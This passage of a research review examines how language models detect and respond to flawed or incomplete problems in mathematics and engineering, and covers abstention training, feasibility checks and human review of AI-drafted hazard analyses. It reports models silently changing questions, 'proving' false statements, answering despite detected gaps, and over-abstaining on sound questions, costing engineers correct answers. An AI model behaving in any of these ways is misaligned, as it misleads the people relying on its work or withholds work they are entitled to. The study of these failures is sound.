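People often misspeak or mistype, and a helpful listener corrects for it. Some of these replies may answer the question the user meant to ask. If so, we would expect models to correct a question mainly when there is one obvious correction, and we would expect the resulting answer to be useful to the user.

Some of the mechanics replies look like this, particularly those that dropped the bad gauge reading and said so. The leopard reply does too, which is why AbstentionBench gives credit for it. The yarn problem is different because it has two equally good repairs with different answers, and DeepSeek-R1 chose one without telling the user.

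The explanation fails for most of BrokenArXiv. A silent repair earns half marks, so a model that sensibly repaired every statement would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%, so at least 91% of its replies earned nothing. Those replies either gave a supposed proof of the false statement as written or changed the statement so slightly that it still contradicted the paper. The explanation also fails for the drug requests. Someone who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol may well have meant "ibuprofen", but a model that made that correction would have written about ibuprofen.

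Telling a model to check its own work doesn't reliably help. When the MathArena researchers gave three models up to two rounds of criticism and revision, Gemini's score on the false statements rose from 14% to 35%, but GLM 5.1's stayed at about 12%. The models mostly tried to fix the broken proof without reconsidering the statement.

### Why the mechanics results look so much better

In September 2026, three models rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's harder flawed problems, partly because they are newer than the models in earlier studies. The drug study used models from the GPT-4 era, and Li and colleagues' models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Models have improved quickly since then. GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4 on BrokenArXiv, and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on the flawed mechanics problems.

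Age can't be the whole explanation, because two models were given both kinds of test. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 mechanics problems (93%) and scored 72% on BrokenArXiv, a modest difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 22 of the 30 (73%) but scored only 16% on BrokenArXiv.

Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the kind of flaw. A model can detect an overloaded beam by comparing two numbers, but it has no such comparison to make with a false theorem, and a failed proof may mean only that it needs a cleverer one. Missing data don't force a contradiction either, as the simpler mechanics problems showed.

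How easily models notice missing data also depends on how much of the question is left. AbstentionBench's version of a set of school word problems removes the whole story and keeps only the final question, and o1 abstained on about 95% of these. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed, models hardly ever abstained. MediQ is multiple choice, so a model without those details can still pick from a list of diagnoses. The two sets also differ in subject, so it is a guess that the list explains the difference, but the guess agrees with what Yang and Wang found in mechanics when they changed the answer form.

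Even their original form offered "cannot solve" as a status, whereas BrokenArXiv's prompt asks for a proof and has no such option. But offering "I don't know" helped little with the small models Liu and colleagues used, so a suitable option seems to help mainly when the model is strong enough to find the flaw.

Differences in scoring, by contrast, make the gap look slightly smaller than it would in a fair comparison. Yang and Wang counted Claude Fable 5.1's replies about the gauge as failures, but it would probably have received credit for them under AbstentionBench's rules. The mechanics scores are therefore high despite a stricter rule.

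Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on current models. A researcher could easily do so by giving GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the MediQ questions with and without a "cannot tell" option, and a set of beam problems with the same flaw stated once as a contradiction and once as a missing value. If the models still picked a diagnosis when given no information about the patient, their perfect score on beams would be due more to the beam problems themselves than to a general tendency to check whether a question can be answered.

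## What makes models stop or ask for help when they should?

When a question lacks a value, a model may fail to notice, or it may notice and answer anyway. Researchers have nearly trained models out of answering anyway, at least when the problem is missing information. Training has also helped models notice more gaps, but less consistently, and none of the studies tests such training on a case like a short column. Engineering firms therefore also need checks outside the model, and people who know what to look for.

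### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues define the detection-to-abstention gap as how often a model recognises in its reasoning that information is missing, minus how often it then declines to answer. Before extra training, Qwen3-30B detected missing information in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%. After ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing information, it detected the problem in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%. However, the paper's tables list detection at 69.4% for the same run, which would shrink the gap from 14 points to 6. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still had a gap of 12 points after the same training.

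The Judge-Then-Solve method (May 2026) makes the model decide whether a problem can be answered before trying to solve it. Each reply opens with a short block in which the model lists the given information and what it has to find, checks whether anything it needs is missing, and concludes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the conclusion is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and say what is missing. Otherwise it solves the problem. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the model has to work out how many slices are left. It finds that the total number of slices is missing and stops.

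The model first learns this format by imitating 1,091 replies that another model wrote. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward in four parts:

- Format: 1 point for following the structure.
- Consistency: 1 point if the model does what its judgement implies.
- Task: 1 point for abstaining when information is missing or for answering a sound question correctly, −1 for abstaining on a sound question, and 0 otherwise. This part counts only if the reply has earned the first two points.
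- Length: at most 0.1 points either way, and only for failures. Among replies that answered a flawed question, shorter ones score higher. Among wrong answers and refusals on sound questions, longer ones do.

Leaving length aside, a model that abstains on a flawed question earns 3 points. A model that judges the question answerable and answers it earns 2, and a model that judges it unanswerable but answers anyway earns 1.

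The reward also implies a threshold for stopping. Suppose a model would certainly solve the question if no information were missing, and assigns probability p to something being missing. Abstaining scores p − (1 − p) task points on average and answering scores 1 − p, so abstaining scores higher only if p > 2/3. Someone checking a bridge would want the model to stop at a much lower probability. Deducting 9 points for answering a question with missing information would lower the threshold to 1/6.

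| Model and method | Missing information detected | Abstained | Sound questions answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, instruction to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
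| Qwen3, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, instruction to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstain almost every time they detect a gap. The format nearly guarantees this, since a model that has written "unanswerable" has to stop. The method also makes the DeepSeek model much better at detecting gaps, but Qwen3 detects no more than it does with a plain instruction to check first. Qwen3 still answers more than a quarter of the flawed questions, nearly always without detecting anything wrong.

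The models lose more correct answers on sound questions than the table suggests. Its accuracy figures seem to cover only the questions that a model answered, because one variant's accuracy is higher than its answer rate. If so, the share of all sound questions that the model gets right falls from 92% to about 80% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to about 88% for Qwen3. Gu and colleagues call the trade-off mild and argue that in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal. That may be true of medicine, but losing one correct answer in ten would be noticeable in a design office.

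### Asking instead of refusing

A bare refusal leaves the engineer to work out what the model needs. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, therefore give different rewards to five kinds of reply. Applied to a column whose end conditions are missing, their scale would look like this:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks how the ends are held | 1.0 |
| Gives the buckling load as a formula containing the effective length | 0.6 |
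| Says only that the load cannot be determined | 0.3 |
| States that it assumes hinged ends, then gives a number | −0.3 |
| Gives a number without mentioning the ends | −1.0 |

Many engineers would rank the stated assumption above the bare refusal, because they could correct it in seconds.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 51.7 out of 100 on held-out problems. The same model scored 8.7 after ordinary training on solvable problems and 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know", so most of the gain comes from including flawed problems at all. GPT-5 graded the replies on the same scale used in training, which favours the method.

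Tong and colleagues also varied the share of flawed problems in the training data. Increasing it from 10% to 50% raised the score from 28 to 53, but accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on school mathematics and from 63% to 53% on competition problems.

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask for missing information. When a model asks, the training program supplies the information and the model goes on to solve the problem. Each turn of delay halves the reward for asking. Training raised the share of gaps that a 1.5-billion-parameter model detected from 5% to 91%, and the share of problems it solved from 2% to 62%. False alarms stayed low, at about 3.5% of complete problems, judging by the paper's precision and recall figures. For a model twice as large, a plain instruction in the prompt raised detection from 28% to 82%, and training added only 6 more points.

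The training program always has the missing value, but an engineer may reply that nobody recorded how the column's ends are held. Qiu and colleagues tested evasive replies such as "I don't know", and the small model handled 87% of those cases correctly after training, up from 63% before.

### From missing data to violated assumptions

The training carries over between subjects. Gu and colleagues trained models mainly on mathematics and tested them on history, science and medicine as well, and Qiu and colleagues' models also improved on general-knowledge questions. But in all these tests, the flawed questions were flawed because they lacked information.

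A short-column problem supplies every value the formula needs. A Judge-Then-Solve model would therefore list the column's length, section, steel and end conditions, label the problem "answerable" and calculate 1,295 MPa. To catch the error, the model would also have to recall the conditions of the method and list them in the opening block.

Research on contradictory problems suggests that models need examples of each kind of flaw. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models mostly on puzzles, such as mazes with no way out. Without unsolvable examples, the models did not learn to detect unsolvable problems, and penalising false refusals made them stop refusing altogether. With such examples, one model's overall detection rate rose from 39% to 87.5%. On competition mathematics, which supplied only 32 of the 289 unsolvable training problems,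 it rose from 15% to 40%. But the contradictions in these mathematics problems may be harder to find, since Gemini 3, a much larger model without this training, detected only 21% of them.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about documents and images. When the researchers added a caption that contradicted otherwise intact evidence, models abstained about 38% of the time, compared with an average of about 75% for that set of questions. They tended to reconcile the conflict, much as the mechanics models did with the bad gauge reading.

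Training on problems with missing data will therefore probably do little to make models stop or ask for help when an assumption is violated, although nobody seems to have measured this. Gu and colleagues have published their code and data, so a researcher could cheaply train a Judge-Then-Solve model and test it on a mix of short and slender columns.

### A separate check before the answer

A firm that cannot retrain a model can still add a check before the model gives a full answer. The simplest check is to ask the model only whether the design is possible, such as whether a beam can carry its stated load or a disk can reach its stated speed. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected every impossible design and no possible ones when asked this question alone, though it had accepted about half of the impossible designs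 in full answers. GPT-6-Luna still failed to reject 6 of 20 impossible disks.

This may work partly because the question names the doubtful quantity. Asking generally whether the premises are sound seems much less effective. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which used real questions from an internet forum, models mostly called the premises sound whether they were or not. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, gave an average score of 0.93 to questions with sound premises and 0.84 to questions with a false premise.

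A feasibility question can catch an impossible state but not a column too short for Euler's formula, because such a column can exist. To catch that, the firm would have to ask whether the column is slender enough for the formula, and it can add such questions only for limits it has already thought of. The feasibility question isn't designed for missing data either.

A solver can do the comparison instead. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, the researchers also gave models a reference sheet that showed the correct limit and whether the load or speed was above or below it. With the sheet, the models rejected 79 of 80 flawed designs in one answer format and all 80 in another. Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 flawed problems that it accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below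 the stated load or speed. The firm's software, not the model, should therefore compare the numbers and hold back the answer when the load or speed exceeds the limit.

A solver can check any condition written as a number, such as the slenderness limit of a column, but the check works only if the number is right. A check against λ = 91, where Euler's stress equals yield, passes a column with λ = 95, even though Euler's formula overstates that column's strength by about 45%. A check against λ = 137, where the steel code changes formula, would catch it. A solver can also expose a missing value by failing to run, unless the model fills the gap with a guess. A solver can't determine whether a standard applies to a product.

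For that, a program can look up the scope clause of the standard the engineer has named, and the model can go through the inclusions and exclusions one at a time. This might catch the van with joystick steering or the toy car with a petrol engine. Models rated machine hazards far more dependably with the standard's rules in the prompt. That is encouraging, but those rules were easier to apply than a word like "unique". The lookup can't catch a condition that the clause leaves out, such as ISO 26262's assumption of an average driver. None of the three checks would have caught the sway of the Millennium Bridge, because the designers didn't know they needed to check for it.

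### Engineers as reviewers

Many firms plan to let the model write the analysis and have an engineer review it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this can produce a worse analysis than the engineer would have written alone. Its running example is a company that makes humanoid robots to care for elderly people at home. A model trained on general robotics texts might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit how a person with dementia could misread the robot's warnings. An unexpected arm movement is a minor risk in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in that person's home.

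Siddique describes four ways in which the model's list weakens the reviewer's search for other hazards, and gives each an illustrative value:

- The list narrows the range of hazards that come to mind (0.8).
- The reviewer spends most of the time verifying the list, leaving about 30% for finding other hazards (0.3).
- The reviewer drops some of their own findings because the model didn't list them (0.7).
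- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule by 40% (0.6).

Multiplied together, these values leave the reviewer with about a tenth of their usual ability to find what the model missed. If the model finds 65% of the hazards and the engineer alone would find 85%, the two together find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68,

or 17 points less than the engineer alone. Let a be the model's share, h the engineer's and s the product of the four values. The model's help does not degrade the analysis only if

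a ≥ h(1 − s) / (1 − s·h).

With these values the threshold is about 0.84, so the model has to be nearly as good as the engineer. The paper gives 0.74, but a model that finds 74% of the hazards would bring the total to only about 76%.

Other arrangements do better under the same formula. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and the model then looks for gaps, the total is about 90%. If three engineers and the model work separately and combine their lists, the total is 88%, but nearly all of that comes from the engineers, since removing the model changes the result by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the model only formats documents and checks cross-references, the total is 84%.

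Siddique says nobody has measured the four values in safety engineering, so the percentages are only illustrations. The 90% also assumes that the engineer has the full schedule for the first analysis, although the paper says time pressure applies there too. Reducing the engineer's 85% by the same factor of 0.6 lowers the total to about 67%, no better than reviewing the model's draft. A firm that changes the order of work but still cuts the schedule may therefore gain nothing.

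Most of the evidence that people rely too much on AI tools comes from fields other than engineering. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This is relevant to atypical cases, where a model is most likely to be wrong. But safety engineers may be more suspicious than consultants of a table that looks finished.

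Siddique concludes that assessors should qualify the whole workflow as well as the software. Existing rules require assessors to check whether a tool's output is correct, but a list can contain only correct hazards and still keep the reviewer from thinking of others. An assessor should ask who wrote the first list, whether the model is good enough for that arrangement, and which hazards came from the model. The same concern applies to scope, because an engineer who receives a completed ISO 26262 table for the joystick van will probably check the ratings and never ask whether the standard applies. It would be safer for the engineer to decide in writing whether it applies before opening the table.

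Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, build some safeguards into the software. Their tool uses STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands and interactions, including those between parts that all work as designed. They also applied STPA to the tool and turned the results into rules for it. For every command in the system, the program creates a slot for each of four ways the command could be unsafe, and the model must fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague requirements and unverified standards. If any errors remain, the tool blocks PDFs and emails until an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

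Adding 21 specific rules to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on a test of 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Specific instructions seem to matter, though the researchers wrote both the rules and the test.

The tool does less for scope. One of its rules is called "Scope Confirmation", but none of the eight automatic checks covers it. The check on standards compares citations with a reference list, so it can catch an invented standard but not a real one that doesn't apply. When one model's replies were cut off, the tool entered "not applicable" in eight slots and logged the fault. A reader who skipped the log could mistake those entries for considered judgements.

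### The cost of stopping too often

In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn engineers against both rejecting these tools without good reason and relying on them too much. False alarms are an obvious way to lose engineers' trust. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 10 atypical ones, a model with Qwen3's rates under Judge-Then-Solve would raise about 7 correct flags and 52 false ones. If each flag took 20 minutes to check, an engineer would spend nearly 20 hours finding the 7 correct ones.

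Engineers may also stop reading a model's flags if most of them are groundless. None of the training studies measures this, because they all evaluate only the model's reply. More abstention could therefore improve a model's test score without helping the firm catch more atypical cases.

Inviting models to report flaws may also make them less accurate on sound problems, as Yang and Wang's retest hinted.

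If a model gives a provisional answer and names the condition it doubts, a false alarm wastes only a minute of the engineer's time, whereas a needless refusal leaves the engineer without the calculation. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues takes a similar approach, since it blocks only the versions meant for other people and always lets the engineer read the draft. It also records the reason for each override, so if engineers enter the same sentence every week, the firm can see that they have stopped reading the flags.
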